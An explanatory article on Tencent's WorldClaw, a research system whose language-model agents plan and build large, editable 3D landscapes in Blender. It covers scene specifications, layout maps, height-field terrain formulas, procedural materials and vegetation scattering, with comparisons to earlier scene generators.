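# WorldClaw, Tencent's system for generating 3D worlds from short prompts

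## What WorldClaw is and what a 3D world is made of

WorldClaw is a research system that turns a short written prompt into a large 3D landscape. It comes from Hunyuan, the AI model group of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The landscape has hills, coasts and valleys, with houses, trees, boats and other objects that a user can select and change one at a time. A language model plans the world, writes much of the code for it, and uses other models to generate images, cut objects out of them and turn the cut-outs into 3D shapes. Blender, a free 3D program, holds the scene as it is built.

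*Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale* (2026), a technical report by Guo, Li and colleagues dated 8 August, describes the method. Tencent Hunyuan announced the work on 11 August, and a project page shows example worlds. The latest account of the code is *What Is Tencent's WorldClaw?*, a post from early September 2026 by MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools for building apps. According to the post, the project had a GitHub repository, but it contained no usable code, and there was no release or confirmed date for one.

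Tencent does offer the public a tool for making single 3D objects from text, images or sketches, the Hunyuan 3D engine, which it launched worldwide in November 2025 (Tencent, 2025). The service now uses the Hy3D 3.6 model, released on 27 November 2026. Anyone can make five objects a day with it for free, and developers can call it from their own software, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026). It can make a pirate's chest or a ship, but somebody still has to decide what the island looks like and where the ship goes, which is the work WorldClaw automates. Tencent Hunyuan's *HY World 2.0* is a separate generator that makes whole scenes. Anyone can download its code, but its scenes cannot be separated into individual objects.

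### One sentence in, one world out

One of the published prompts describes "a tropical island that serves as a pirate stronghold", in the adventurous spirit of the manga *One Piece*. It does not specify how large the island is, how high the hills rise, where the harbour is, how many ships are in it or what the houses look like. A human level designer would make hundreds of such decisions before finishing the island, and WorldClaw has to make them too. The world it generated from this prompt has an irregular coastline, separate pieces of land, dense vegetation, settlements, docks and ships.

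Guo and colleagues want the generated world to be walkable, consistent and editable. In a walkable world, the viewer can move the camera anywhere, including down to eye level between the houses, whereas a video shows only the path that was filmed. A game character can't walk there until navigation, physics and interaction are added in a game engine. In a consistent world, the harbour seen from the hilltop is the same, ships included, when the viewer gets down to it. In an editable world, somebody can move one of those ships without disturbing the rest.

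### Surfaces and blobs

The most common way to store a 3D object is a mesh, which is a list of points in space and a list of which points join to form flat faces, usually triangles. A cube needs eight points and twelve triangles. A ship's carved figurehead may need hundreds of thousands. TMTPost's *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图* reported that Hy3D 3.6 can produce up to two million faces for one object. A mesh describes only an object's surface, so a barrel that looks solid is normally hollow.

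Shape alone would leave the barrel grey, so each mesh also needs a material, which describes how the surface looks under light. Materials usually come as several flat images, called texture maps, that the software wraps around the mesh. One map gives the base colour (albedo). Another gives the roughness, which determines whether a lamp makes a sharp glint or a dull sheen on the surface. A third, the normal map, changes the direction each spot appears to face, so a flat plank seems to have grain and cracks that its mesh lacks. Artists call this approach physically based rendering (PBR). The colour map has no painted-in shadows, so the same barrel looks right at noon and by torchlight.

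When WorldClaw improves objects, it gives large ones maps of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and small ones maps of 1,024 by 1,024. Hy3D 3.6 goes up to 8K maps, which have about sixteen times as many pixels as WorldClaw's larger maps.

Many recent scene generators instead store the world as Gaussian splats. A splat is a soft coloured blob with a position, a size, a stretch in some direction and a degree of transparency. A scene may contain millions of them. To draw a view, the software projects the splats onto the screen and blends them where they overlap. Other software has already fitted the splats to photographs or generated pictures, so the result can look very much like a photograph. But the data doesn't mark the boundaries between objects, such as a boat and the water around it.

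Roughly speaking, meshes are editable and splats are not. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the launch page of a rival world generator, users can export a world as splats, a mesh or a video. But a mesh of a whole village can be one continuous surface that runs over the street, up the wall and across the roof. WorldClaw adds a separate mesh for each object and a record of the object's position, size and orientation. Each copy of an object in the scene is called an instance.

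### Why an artist wants separate objects

Suppose an artist wants to move the pirate island's tavern to the other side of the dock. The artist can just change the tavern's position if it is an instance. In a scene made of one fused surface, the artist has to cut the tavern out by hand, patch the hole in the ground and model whatever the cut exposed. MindStudio makes the same point with carts and lamp posts, and adds that people already build game levels and animated scenes by moving, copying, resizing and swapping pieces.

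Separate objects also have less visible benefits. A game engine attaches behaviour to objects, so a barrel can explode only if it is an object of its own. Copies also take little memory, because five thousand palm trees can share one mesh, and the computer stores only that mesh and the placement of each tree. WorldClaw does this with the rocks and plants it scatters over the ground, making a few reusable pieces (assets) and placing each many times.

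WorldClaw usually separates a scene into objects, but not objects into their parts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that current 3D generators do not consistently recover an object's parts, its joints or how it works. The tavern may be separate from the dock while its door is still fused to the wall. They also acknowledge that the approach is slow, because the system reconstructs objects one by one and then makes several rounds of repairs. The time and computation required grow with the number of objects. For a simple scene that nobody intends to edit, a method that generates everything at once would be quicker.

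### The ground and the camera

A height field is often a more convenient way to represent terrain than an ordinary mesh. It is a function $H(\mathbf{x})$ that takes a position $\mathbf{x}$ on the flat map and returns the elevation of the ground there. In practice it is often a grid of numbers. A grid of a thousand by a thousand points, spaced one metre apart, covers about a square kilometre, and joining neighbouring points gives a mesh of about two million triangles. This suits a system run by code because it can reshape the land with arithmetic. To raise the island's interior by forty metres, a program adds 40 to the numbers in that region. Because each point on the map has exactly one elevation, a height field can represent a steep cliff but not an overhang or a sea cave. A pirate cove with a rock roof would have to be added as a separate object.

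A camera, in 3D software, is a set of numbers. The extrinsics give its position and the direction it points in. The intrinsics describe the lens and the image grid, and the important one is the focal length $f$, measured in pixels. An object of width $W$ facing the camera at distance $Z$ takes up

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a house ten metres wide and 100 metres away takes up 100 pixels. So does a five-metre hut at 50 metres. A picture by itself cannot settle which of the two it shows, and this matters a good deal for WorldClaw, which paints objects into pictures of the terrain before it has any 3D version of them. It can recover the distance because it made the picture of the terrain itself, so it knows the camera's numbers and can work out how far away the ground is at any pixel.

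Rendering means making a picture of a 3D scene from a given camera, and the picture can show more than colours. A depth render shows how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera, and a normal render shows which way that surface faces. An instance render gives every object its own flat colour. Guo and colleagues include all of these beside their example worlds. The instance renders are the most informative because they show whether the objects are separate; a fused scene would appear in a single colour.

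### The three stages

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. WorldClaw's agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic. The developers gave them "skills", each of which lets an agent do one kind of job with the right models and 3D tools. The agents control Blender through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. They can build part of the scene with code, render it, look at the picture and change the code.

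WorldClaw builds a world in three stages. In the first, agents expand the prompt into a scene specification, a structured plan of regions, terrain, objects, style and spatial relations. For the pirate island, this stage would decide where the harbour and settlement sit relative to each other. The second stage builds the ground of the whole world. OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 draws a layout map, a flat view from above in which each colour stands for a terrain type. The agent turns the map into a height field in Blender, covers it with materials and scatters rocks and plants made by Tencent's Hunyuan3D. In the third stage, the agent picks out regions that need particular objects, such as the docks. It renders the bare ground there and has an image model paint the missing objects into the picture. Meta's SAM 3 then marks which pixels belong to which object (segmentation), and a related model,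 SAM 3D, reconstructs each object as a mesh. The system places each mesh on the terrain where the painted object stood, and Hunyuan3D reworks any meshes that came out badly. The terrain and object stages both end with a refinement loop, in which an agent renders the scene, looks for faults, edits the scene and renders it again.

Guo and colleagues write each stage as a function. The first takes the prompt $q$ and returns the scene specification, $\mathcal{P} = F_{\text{plan}}(q)$. The second makes the terrain from that specification, so $\mathcal{T} = F_{\text{terrain}}(\mathcal{P})$. The third needs both of these to produce the set of placed objects, $\mathcal{O} = F_{\text{region}}(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$. The finished world combines $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{O}$. What matters here is which letters stand inside the brackets. The objects depend on the terrain, while the terrain does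 not depend on the objects, so the shape of the island is settled before the first tavern exists. (There is one exception. At the very end the agent may flatten or raise the ground directly beneath an object to make it sit properly.)

The system works in this order because the things every region shares, such as the coastline and the overall style, must be consistent across the whole map, whereas the details of a dock matter only near the dock. It can therefore fix the shared things once and add detail only where the plan specifies it. The weakness of this order is that errors in the layout tend to persist. The terrain repairs are designed to preserve the layout, so if the layout map puts the harbour in the wrong place, later steps will mostly refine the harbour without moving it.

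### The models and tools

| Component | Maker | Job in WorldClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Acts as the agent throughout: plans, writes code, calls the other tools, inspects renders |
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | Draws the layout map and reference pictures of rocks and plants; paints objects into pictures of the terrain |
| SAM 3 | Meta | Marks the pixels of each painted object |
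| SAM 3D | Meta | Turns each cut-out object into a first mesh |
| Hunyuan3D | Tencent | Makes the reusable rocks and plants; improves weak meshes and their materials |
| Blender 5.1.1 | Blender Foundation | Builds the terrain, holds the scene and renders it |

According to its developers, WorldClaw uses SAM 3D to make the first version of each regional object, and uses Hunyuan3D where the shape or surface is not good enough. MindStudio's account omits SAM 3D and says Hunyuan3D converts every cut-out into 3D.

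Guo and colleagues cite the 2025 papers on Hunyuan3D 2.1 and 2.5, so Hy3D 3.6 is probably much newer than the version they used. They say the quality of the 3D generator directly limits how good the finished world looks. A newer generator might therefore improve the taverns and ships, but it wouldn't fix a poor plan or a bad layout map.

The models that do the planning and the painting are harder to replace. In Tencent's experiments, open-source language models often failed to write terrain and material programs that both ran and matched the request. Open-source image models often produced unusable layout maps, or changed an object's appearance or pose while extracting it. Tencent ran the experiments on a server with four NVIDIA H20 graphics processors, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-Image-2 are closed models that run on their makers' services. Even if Tencent publishes the code, anyone who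 wants comparable worlds will probably have to pay two other companies for each one.

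## Turning one sentence into a plan for a world

In WorldClaw's first stage, two agents read the prompt and write the scene specification, which every later step uses. This stage produces no pictures or shapes. In one prompt published in *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*, for example, the user asks for a canyon with "a river flowing through the entire canyon" and primitive tribal villages scattered along the cliffs and the valley floor.

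### Why the prompt cannot go straight to the generators

Like the pirate prompt, this one leaves out most of the details needed to build the world, such as the height of the canyon walls and the number of huts. If the models received only the prompt, they would each fill these gaps differently.

The words in the prompt can also be ambiguous. A village "along the cliffs" could stand on the rim, on ledges halfway up or in caves in the rock face. If the model that draws the layout map puts the villages on the rim, but the model that later paints the huts puts them on ledges, the huts will have no ledges to stand on. Giving both models the same written plan avoids this. The plan can also be based on a reading that the system can build. Caves would be a poor choice because a height field cannot represent them.

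### Two agents with different jobs

The intent analysis agent runs first. It standardizes the wording of the prompt and lists what the user stated, but is not allowed to add anything. The list covers the type of scene, theme and style, important regions and objects, spatial relationships, and any preferences. For the canyon, it is only a few lines long.

The scene planning agent then receives this list and the original prompt. It resolves the ambiguous phrases and fills in the details that later steps need. A predefined schema, a form with fixed fields, determines what counts as missing. If the form has a field for the surface of each region, the agent has to choose a rock for the cliffs, even though the user never mentioned one. Without the form, a language model asked to describe the canyon in more detail might well describe the morning mist at length and leave out the height of the walls.

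The separation protects the user's requirements from the planner's inventions. If a single agent did both jobs, it might write "five thatched villages on the valley floor". The thatch would be a guess, and the cliff villages the user requested would be missing, but a reader couldn't tell either from that sentence alone. A separate list of the user's requirements makes the omission easy to find, and the list is easy to check because every item should trace back to words in the prompt.

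The argument for the intent agent is sensible, but Guo and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed it, so nobody outside the team can tell how much it improves the worlds.

### What the specification contains

The scene specification has three parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{C}_{\text{terrain}}, \mathcal{C}_{\text{object}})$$

$\mathcal{R}$ lists the main regions, their attributes and how they relate. $\mathcal{C}_{\text{terrain}}$ describes each region's terrain type, landforms, surface, rocks and plants. $\mathcal{C}_{\text{object}}$ lists the kinds of object the world needs, with their appearance, approximate density and the regions they belong in. Properties of the whole world, such as its theme and atmosphere, go into these parts as shared attributes so that the huts and the cliffs follow the same style.

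This is still too vague to build from. It may place the valley floor between two cliffs without giving the boundaries between them or the size of the world. At the start of the second stage, a terrain planning agent therefore turns the details about the ground into a more exact terrain specification, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{terrain}}$, which has four parts.

The layout part, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{layout}}$, gives the region categories, their relative positions, which ones touch, and roughly how much of the map each covers. It becomes the instruction for the layout map. The asset part, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{asset}}$, lists the rocks and plants to scatter, where to place them and how densely. The material part, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{material}}$, describes the surfaces. The last part, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{terrain}}$, is a set of numbers that a program uses to shape the ground, including the size of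 the world, the base elevation of each region and the width of the strip where two regions blend.

Guo and colleagues separate planning from shaping the terrain because many different terrains fit the same description. A model that interpreted the words, invented the missing details and shaped the land in one step could produce an attractive canyon with its regions in the wrong places. With a written plan in between, someone can spot that mistake before anything is built in 3D.

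### The canyon as a specification

The table illustrates what a plan for the canyon could look like. The middle column follows the published prompt, and the right column gives invented examples of what the planning agents might add.

| Part of the plan | Stated by the user | Added by the planning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regions, $\mathcal{R}$ | A canyon; a river through all of it; cliffs; a valley floor | A flat rim above the cliffs; ledges halfway up the walls |
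| Terrain, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{terrain}}$ | Nothing beyond the regions | Layered red sandstone; gravel banks; dry scrub; fallen boulders |
| Objects, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{object}}$ | Primitive tribal villages, scattered along the cliffs and valley floor | Three villages on the valley floor and two on ledges; about ten huts in each; timber and thatch |
| Shared style | Primitive, tribal | Realistic; late-afternoon light |
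| Layout, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{layout}}$ | The river runs from one end of the canyon to the other | River 5% of the map, valley floor 35%, walls 20%, rim 40% |
| Assets, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{asset}}$ | Nothing | Boulders thickest at the foot of the walls; scrub sparse on the rim |
| Materials, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{material}}$ | Nothing | Banded rock on the walls; wet gravel by the river |
| Numbers, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{terrain}}$ | Nothing | 2,000 by 1,000 metres; base elevations of 0 m for the river, 5 m for the valley floor and 140 m for the rim |

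The planner chose most of the details of this world, which are shown on the right-hand side. It could make the rock grey or build seven villages and still match the prompt, but stopping the river halfway or moving every village to the valley floor would contradict it. The ledges are harder to judge. The planner interpreted "along the cliffs" to mean on ledges, so a user who meant the rim would find the villages in the wrong place. WorldClaw's published method has no step in which the agent asks the user what they meant.

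### Looking things up and sketching

Some prompts depend on knowledge that the model may not have in enough detail. Tencent's other examples mention the manga *One Piece*, the desert maps of the game *PUBG* and the look of *Command & Conquer: Red Alert*. When the scene specification contains details like these, the terrain planning agent can use a search tool to collect references. When a complicated arrangement or a visual style is hard to describe in words, the agent can also have an image model make a concept image of the scene. Later steps may use that image as a guide when they generate terrain assets, plan individual regions and paint objects into them.

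Guo and colleagues name several earlier systems that inspired their planning stage. One of them, from *Mind-Brush* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), makes pictures rather than 3D worlds. Its intent agent identifies information it lacks and writes a question for each gap. A search agent finds text that answers the questions, then uses it to correct its search for reference images. A review agent removes irrelevant material and combines the rest with the user's original intention in a final prompt. The system raised the accuracy of the image model Qwen-Image from 0.02 to 0.31 on a benchmark of 500 tasks. He and colleagues designed those tasks around recent news, obscure objects and difficult reasoning, so the gain on a prompt for an ordinary canyon would surely be much smaller.

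In WorldClaw, neither the references nor the concept image may replace anything the user stated. A picture has to show something everywhere, even where a text plan could leave a question open. If huts on flat ground are easier for the image model to generate, the concept image may show all the villages beside the river. A planner that copied the picture would then delete the cliff villages without anyone having decided to. References carry the same risk, because a search for villages in canyons may well turn up famous ruins in a canyon with no river.

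### Holodeck and SceneCraft

Researchers used language models to plan 3D scenes well before WorldClaw. *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) generated furnished rooms from requests such as an apartment for a researcher with a cat. OpenAI's GPT-4 designed the floor plan, chose the materials and listed the furniture, and the system fetched matching objects from a library of about 51,000. GPT-4 specified where objects went using ten kinds of relation, such as "near" and "in front of", rather than positions in metres. A search program then looked for positions that satisfied as many of these relations as possible without letting objects collide or leave the room.

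Yang and colleagues also tested what happens without the search program. They arranged the same furniture in four ways and had people rank pictures of the results. A layout scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. Layouts built from the relations averaged 0.706, and pushing everything against the walls averaged 0.645. When GPT-4 wrote the coordinates itself, the average was 0.364, no better than random placement at 0.369.

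GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. WorldClaw still divides the work in much the same way. Its scene specification gives relations and rough densities, and the exact positions come later, from images and geometry. The exception is $\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{terrain}}$, where a language model writes the measurements directly.

Hu, Iscen and colleagues (2024), in *SceneCraft*, planned larger scenes, with up to a hundred objects. Their agent splits a request into smaller scenes and draws up a graph of relations for each. For a slum street, the houses stand in line, the two rows run parallel and each lamp is near a house. The agent then writes a scoring function $F_r$ for each relation $r$, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and a program searches for the layout with the highest total:

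$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \arg\max_{\mathcal{L}} \sum_{r} F_r(\mathcal{L}_r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ contains the positions, sizes and orientations of the objects in relation $r$. Afterwards, a model that can read images compares a render with the request and corrects the relations or the scoring code. For example, the first score for parallel objects used only their positions, so the agent rewrote it to compare their orientations as well. The agent saves useful corrections in a library for later scenes.

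On 20 test requests, the full system scored 88.9 for meeting the stated constraints. Hu and colleagues then tested it with parts removed. The score fell to 64.5 without the library, to 26.1 without the visual corrections as well, and to 3.2 without the relation graph. A rival called BlenderGPT, which writes Blender commands without such a graph, scored 5.6. When asked to stack three boxes, it put them in a row. BlenderGPT had access to its own renders in this test, but that evidently didn't make up for the lack of a plan.

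Guo and colleagues describe early planners of this kind as mostly one-shot, with limited refinement. That is fair to Holodeck but less so to SceneCraft, where the visual corrections accounted for 38 points. The bigger difference from WorldClaw is that both systems arranged ready-made objects without planning a landscape beneath them.

### Plans that change during construction

Ready-made objects limit what a planner can include in a scene. Holodeck had trouble generating a dental office because its library had no dental X-ray machine. *HOLODECK 2.0* (2025), by Bian, Ren and colleagues, generates its objects instead, as WorldClaw does, and adjusts the finished scene in response to human feedback.

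Other recent systems keep returning to the plan while they build. In *MUSE*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model facing many spatial constraints at once tends to drop some and invent others. Their system, which builds indoor scenes, splits the request into separate requirements and labels each one as something the scene must have, a change the user wants, a style preference, something to preserve or something to avoid. It works on one requirement at a time, checks it, and protects the objects that satisfy it from later edits. In 145 construction tests, MUSE met every goal 80.7% of the time, against 37.9% for the strongest competitor. Its rate fell to 49.6% when it had to edit existing scenes.

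*WorldAgent* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites WorldClaw and goes further by generating worlds that move. For a scene of a flooding hotel corridor, one entry in the specification names the simulator that moves the water, gives a range of frames, and requires the water to cross three steps during those frames. Before the compute-intensive work starts, the agent checks that every object mentioned in the plan exists and that every mandatory requirement has a test. If a test fails later, the agent revises the specification, but not the user's prompt, and repeats the affected steps. WorldClaw's repairs change the terrain and the objects, but Guo and colleagues describe no step that rewrites $\mathcal{P}$.

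Wang and colleagues also gave the same prompts to the underlying models without WorldAgent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.77 for scene completeness on its own and 1.00 with WorldAgent. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 0.96 on its own, so strong models may need less help to include everything a prompt asks for. But the 13 prompts were long and detailed, which makes them a weak test of what happens with a single sentence. WorldAgent also adds simulation skills and checks, so the specification may not explain all of the improvement. With GPT-6 Astra, WorldAgent still made the geometry much better, reducing a measure of how deeply objects sink into each other from 0.22 to 0.04.

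### How a bad plan looks in the finished world

Errors in a plan can be hard to recognise because each entry may look reasonable on its own. In the illustrative canyon, the map is 1,000 metres across and the walls take up a fifth of it, so each wall is 100 metres wide. The ground rises 135 metres over that distance, an average slope of about 53 degrees. If the planner made the map 5,000 metres across and changed nothing else, each wall would be 500 metres wide and the slope would drop to about 15 degrees, turning the cliffs into gentle hillsides. A single wrong elevation can do as much damage. If the river's base elevation is 10 metres and the valley floor's is 5, the river runs along the top of a bank.

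Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such errors happen. Mistakes in scale, numerical parameters or the connections between the parts of a material cause mismatched landforms, wrong-looking surfaces and layouts that depart from the request. Fixing them often takes several rounds of rendering and editing. The terrain repairs can change elevations, blending widths, plant density and texture scale, so they can probably fix a river on a bank.

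A requirement missing from the plan is more dangerous because it may cause no visible fault. If the plan leaves out the villages on the cliffs, the result may be a beautiful canyon with five well-built villages beside the river. An agent that inspects the renders for faults such as floating huts or stretched textures would find nothing to repair. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the world with the user's prompt.

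## Building the terrain

WorldClaw builds the ground of the whole world before it adds any huts. According to *A Review of Digital Terrain Modeling* (Galin, Guérin and colleagues, 2019), artists working on games, films and training simulators usually follow the same order, starting with bare earth and then adding rocks, trees and buildings. The ground beneath a hut determines how high it stands, whether it needs a level platform and what someone can see from its door. If the land changed shape later, the huts on it would be buried or left hanging in the air.

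### Why a flat base fails

Many scene generators start with flat or nearly flat ground and arrange objects on top of it, according to *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*. This works for a living room, but in the canyon from Tencent's prompt, it would put the river, the valley floor and the rim at the same height. A system could place cliff-shaped objects around the edge, but there would be no high ground behind them for a village. Dunes are even harder to fake because they are just the shape of the ground. A flat base also lacks the many level surfaces at different heights that terraces need.

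### Drawing the layout map

The terrain specification describes the regions in words and numbers, so WorldClaw first has to outline them. GPT-Image-2 draws the world from above, using one colour for each terrain type. The canyon might have a blue river winding through a tan valley floor, with red walls on either side and a green rim beyond. A program then matches each colour to a terrain type in a fixed list.

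Indoor planners such as Holodeck use floor plans, which suit straight walls. A riverbank is irregular, and describing one in coordinates could take hundreds of points, but an image model can draw the whole shape at once. The picture has to be unusually plain, though. If the model paints a shadow under the cliffs, it adds a colour that is not on the list, and the program may read the shadow as a strip of some other terrain.

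### From colours to weights

For each region, the program extracts a mask, a grid that contains 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else. WorldClaw smooths these masks into weights between 0 and 1 so that the ground height doesn't jump at the borders. At any point on the map, the weights of all the regions add up to 1.

A standard way to get such weights is to blur each mask and then divide by the total. If $b_r(\mathbf{x})$ is the blurred mask of region $r$ at position $\mathbf{x}$, its weight is

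$$m_r(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{b_r(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_s b_s(\mathbf{x})}$$

The division matters when the program blurs some masks more widely than others. Suppose two neighbouring regions are both 140 metres high, and their blurred masks are both 0.6 at the border. Without the division, the ground there would rise to 168 metres, forming an unintended ridge.

The width of the blur is a compromise between suppressing stray marks and preserving narrow features. Suppose the program averages each mask over a square 60 metres on a side, and the image model has left a stray dot of mountain colour, six metres across, on a plain. The dot gets a weight of about 0.01, so a spire hundreds of metres tall shrinks to a bump of a few metres. But the same blur gives a stream six metres wide a weight of only 0.1, so if the plan puts its bed 20 metres below its banks, the finished channel will be two metres deep.

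### The height formula

The program now has what it needs to calculate the elevation of the ground at every point:

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_r m_r(\mathbf{x})\,\Big[\,h_r + \sum_k w_{rk}\,N_{rk}(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_j \alpha_{rj}\,G_{rj}(\mathbf{x})\,\Big]$$

The square brackets contain the height the ground would have if region $r$ covered the whole world. The weight in front determines how much that height counts at this point. In the middle of a region, that region's weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only its height counts.

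The first term, $h_r$, is the region's base elevation. The second adds noise, which here means a random but smooth function. Neighbouring points get similar values, so the result looks like rolling hills. Each noise pattern $N_{rk}$ has its own frequency, and $w_{rk}$ sets its height in metres.

Guo and colleagues cite *Making maps with noise functions* (2015), a tutorial by Amit Patel on the website Red Blob Games, for this part of the method. Patel starts with a single noise pattern of hills of roughly one size. He then adds a second pattern with hills half as wide and half as high, and a third with hills a quarter of the original size. Because height and width shrink together, the small hills are about as steep as the large ones, and the land looks rugged both from the air and from the ground.

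A small mistake in these numbers can ruin a region. Some noise programs return values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, and Patel warns that some don't document their range. If the agent gives an island a base elevation of 10 metres and adds noise with a height of 40 metres, the island stays above sea level when the values run from 0 to 1, but parts of it sink as far as 30 metres below sea level when they run from −1 to 1.

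The last term adds landforms that plain noise doesn't produce. $G_{rj}$ is a geomorphic operator, a function that shapes the land in a particular way, and $\alpha_{rj}$ sets its strength. Guo and colleagues give peak, dune, terrace and erosion as examples. A peak operator could return 1 at the summit and fall to 0 at the foot, so a strength of 300 would make a mountain 300 metres high. A dune operator could repeat a wave with a long slope on the windward side and a short, steep one on the other.

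Patel makes terraces by rounding each elevation to the nearest of a few levels. With steps of ten metres, 47 becomes 50 and 44 becomes 40. Rounding replaces the existing height, but it can still be used in the formula, which adds terms, if the operator returns the difference between the rounded and original heights, which is +3 for 47 and −4 for 44. A strength of 1 then gives sharp steps, and 0.5 gives softer ones.

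Erosion is harder because the water that cuts a gully comes from higher up the slope. A University of Illinois course page describes simulating it either by tracking water across the whole grid, which takes a few thousand rounds, or by rolling single drops downhill, which takes hundreds of thousands of drops. Imitating the look of erosion without simulating water takes less computation. The blog runevision (2026) describes a filter that does this and can be applied to any height function. Either simulation or imitation would fit into WorldClaw's formula, but Guo and colleagues do not specify which one the agent uses.

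### Where a mountain meets a plain

Suppose a point lies near the border between a mountain region and a plain. The mountain has a base elevation of 200 metres. Its noise has a height of 40 metres and a value of 0.5 at this point, and its peak operator has a strength of 300 metres and a value of 0.6. The mountain's brackets therefore give

$$200 + 40 \times 0.5 + 300 \times 0.6 = 400 \text{ m}$$

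The plain has a base elevation of 20 metres, gentle noise with a height of five metres and a value of 0.4, and no operators:

$$20 + 5 \times 0.4 = 22 \text{ m}$$

If the point is mostly on the plain's side, the weights might be 0.25 for the mountain and 0.75 for the plain:

$$0.25 \times 400 + 0.75 \times 22 = 116.5 \text{ m}$$

Soft weights bring the ground down gradually from 400 metres to 22, whereas a hard border would leave a cliff 378 metres high. The mountain's roughness fades along with its height, so the foothills are smoother than the summit.

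The slope is gentler when the strip where the two regions mix is wider. If both formulas kept these values across a strip 200 metres wide, the ground would rise at an average of 62 degrees, which is still almost a cliff. Across a strip 1,000 metres wide, the average would be about 21 degrees. The wider strip suits foothills, but it would ruin a canyon, where the user wanted an abrupt wall. The planner therefore has to choose blending widths that fit the landforms.

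### Rivers that do not run downhill

The program can calculate each point independently of the others. Patel points out that this makes noise terrain fast to generate, because a computer can work on many points at once, and potentially endless, because a game can generate any part of the map without storing the rest. But a river needs a continuous downhill path, and calculating each point independently can't guarantee one.

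WorldClaw takes the river's route from the layout map. The river region has a single base elevation, so its bed is level on average, and any noise in it creates humps that real water could not cross. For the canyon, the agent can work around this by leaving out the noise and laying a flat sheet of water over the bed. A mountain stream would need an operator that lowers the bed along its course.

*Plate-Local River Generation* (2026) describes a way to generate rivers in endless worlds. The method divides the map into cells called plates, samples the terrain within each plate and traces rivers downhill. The program stores the result and uses it whenever the game needs the ground in that plate. Rivers therefore flow downhill without the program having to process the whole world in advance.

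### Two ways to cover the ground

WorldClaw also creates a surface for every region, using one of two methods. For small areas with a complicated appearance, such as cracked mud beside the river, it generates texture maps for colour, roughness and fine relief. For large areas, the agent writes a procedural material, a small program made of connected Blender nodes. Each node does one simple operation, such as generating noise or mixing two colours.

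A generated texture has a fixed number of pixels. If a texture 2,048 pixels wide covers a plain one kilometre across, each pixel is about half a metre wide, and the ground looks blurred at eye level. If the texture covers only four metres and repeats, each pixel is about two millimetres wide, but the plain then contains 62,500 copies of the same patch, which may look like a grid from a hill. A procedural material can avoid both problems because it calculates each point's colour from its position.

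It can also follow the shape of the land. Infinigen, an earlier generator of natural scenes, makes layered sandstone by calculating the colour from the height above the ground plane. If the canyon's walls used the same method, the bands of rock would line up on both sides of the river, as they often do in a real canyon. An artist could widen the bands by changing one number.

This approach is limited by how well the agent can write these programs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model often produces only fairly simple approximations of the elaborate node networks that artists build. They still find the results encouraging enough to suggest that agents could one day build many of the objects from code as well.

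Where two regions meet, the program blends their materials with the same weights it used for the height. At the point in the example, the surface would be a quarter mountain rock and three quarters grass. *Geodiffussr* (2025) links surface and shape more directly, using an image generator to produce a texture that fits both an elevation map and a text prompt. Its experiments used textures of 32 by 32 pixels, with each pixel covering about 30 metres, which is detailed enough for sketching a landscape but far too coarse for walking through one.

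### Scattering rocks and plants

WorldClaw next covers the ground with copies of the rocks and plants that Hunyuan3D has made. For each kind of rock or plant, the agent picks candidate positions inside the masks of the regions where it belongs, at the density given in the plan. It then rejects or adjusts these positions based on the elevation, the slope and the direction the surface faces.

Slope and direction both come from the gradient $\nabla H$, which measures how fast the ground rises along each axis of the map. Galin and colleagues define the slope $s$ and the surface normal $\mathbf{n}$, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the ground, as

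$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \nabla H(\mathbf{x}) \rVert, \qquad \mathbf{n}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{(-\nabla H(\mathbf{x}),\, 1)}{\lVert (\nabla H(\mathbf{x}),\, 1) \rVert}$$

If the ground rises three metres for every four metres east, the slope is 0.75, or about 37 degrees. The normal is $(-0.6, 0, 0.8)$, so the hillside faces west and up.

A rule for pines could keep only the candidates below 300 metres where the last number of the normal is above 0.9. That excludes ground steeper than about 26 degrees, so no pine would grow on this hillside. Another rule could use the first two numbers to put moss on slopes that face away from the sun. (These thresholds are invented, since Guo and colleagues do not publish theirs.)

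The system also has to fit each surviving copy to the ground. If a boulder with a flat base two metres wide were placed level on the same hillside, its downhill edge would float 75 centimetres above the ground and its uphill edge would be buried just as deep. Tilting the boulder to match the surface normal closes the gap. A tree has to stay upright, so sinking its trunk slightly into the soil works better.

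Filtering can leave less vegetation than planned. If the plan calls for 1,000 pines and 600 of the candidate positions are on slopes that are too steep, only 400 trees remain unless the program keeps looking for more positions. Purely random positions also form clumps and gaps, so Red Blob Games recommends Poisson disc sampling, which keeps a minimum distance between points. Shortening that distance makes the vegetation denser, so the same method can produce scrub or jungle.

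### One map for shape, surface and plants

The layout map has now determined the shape of the land, its surface and its vegetation. These could easily have conflicted if separate models had produced them independently. *LatticeWorld* (2025), a system that generates game worlds from text and sketches, addresses the same problem by giving its layout model information about the land's height, so that snow falls on mountaintops and not on lakes.

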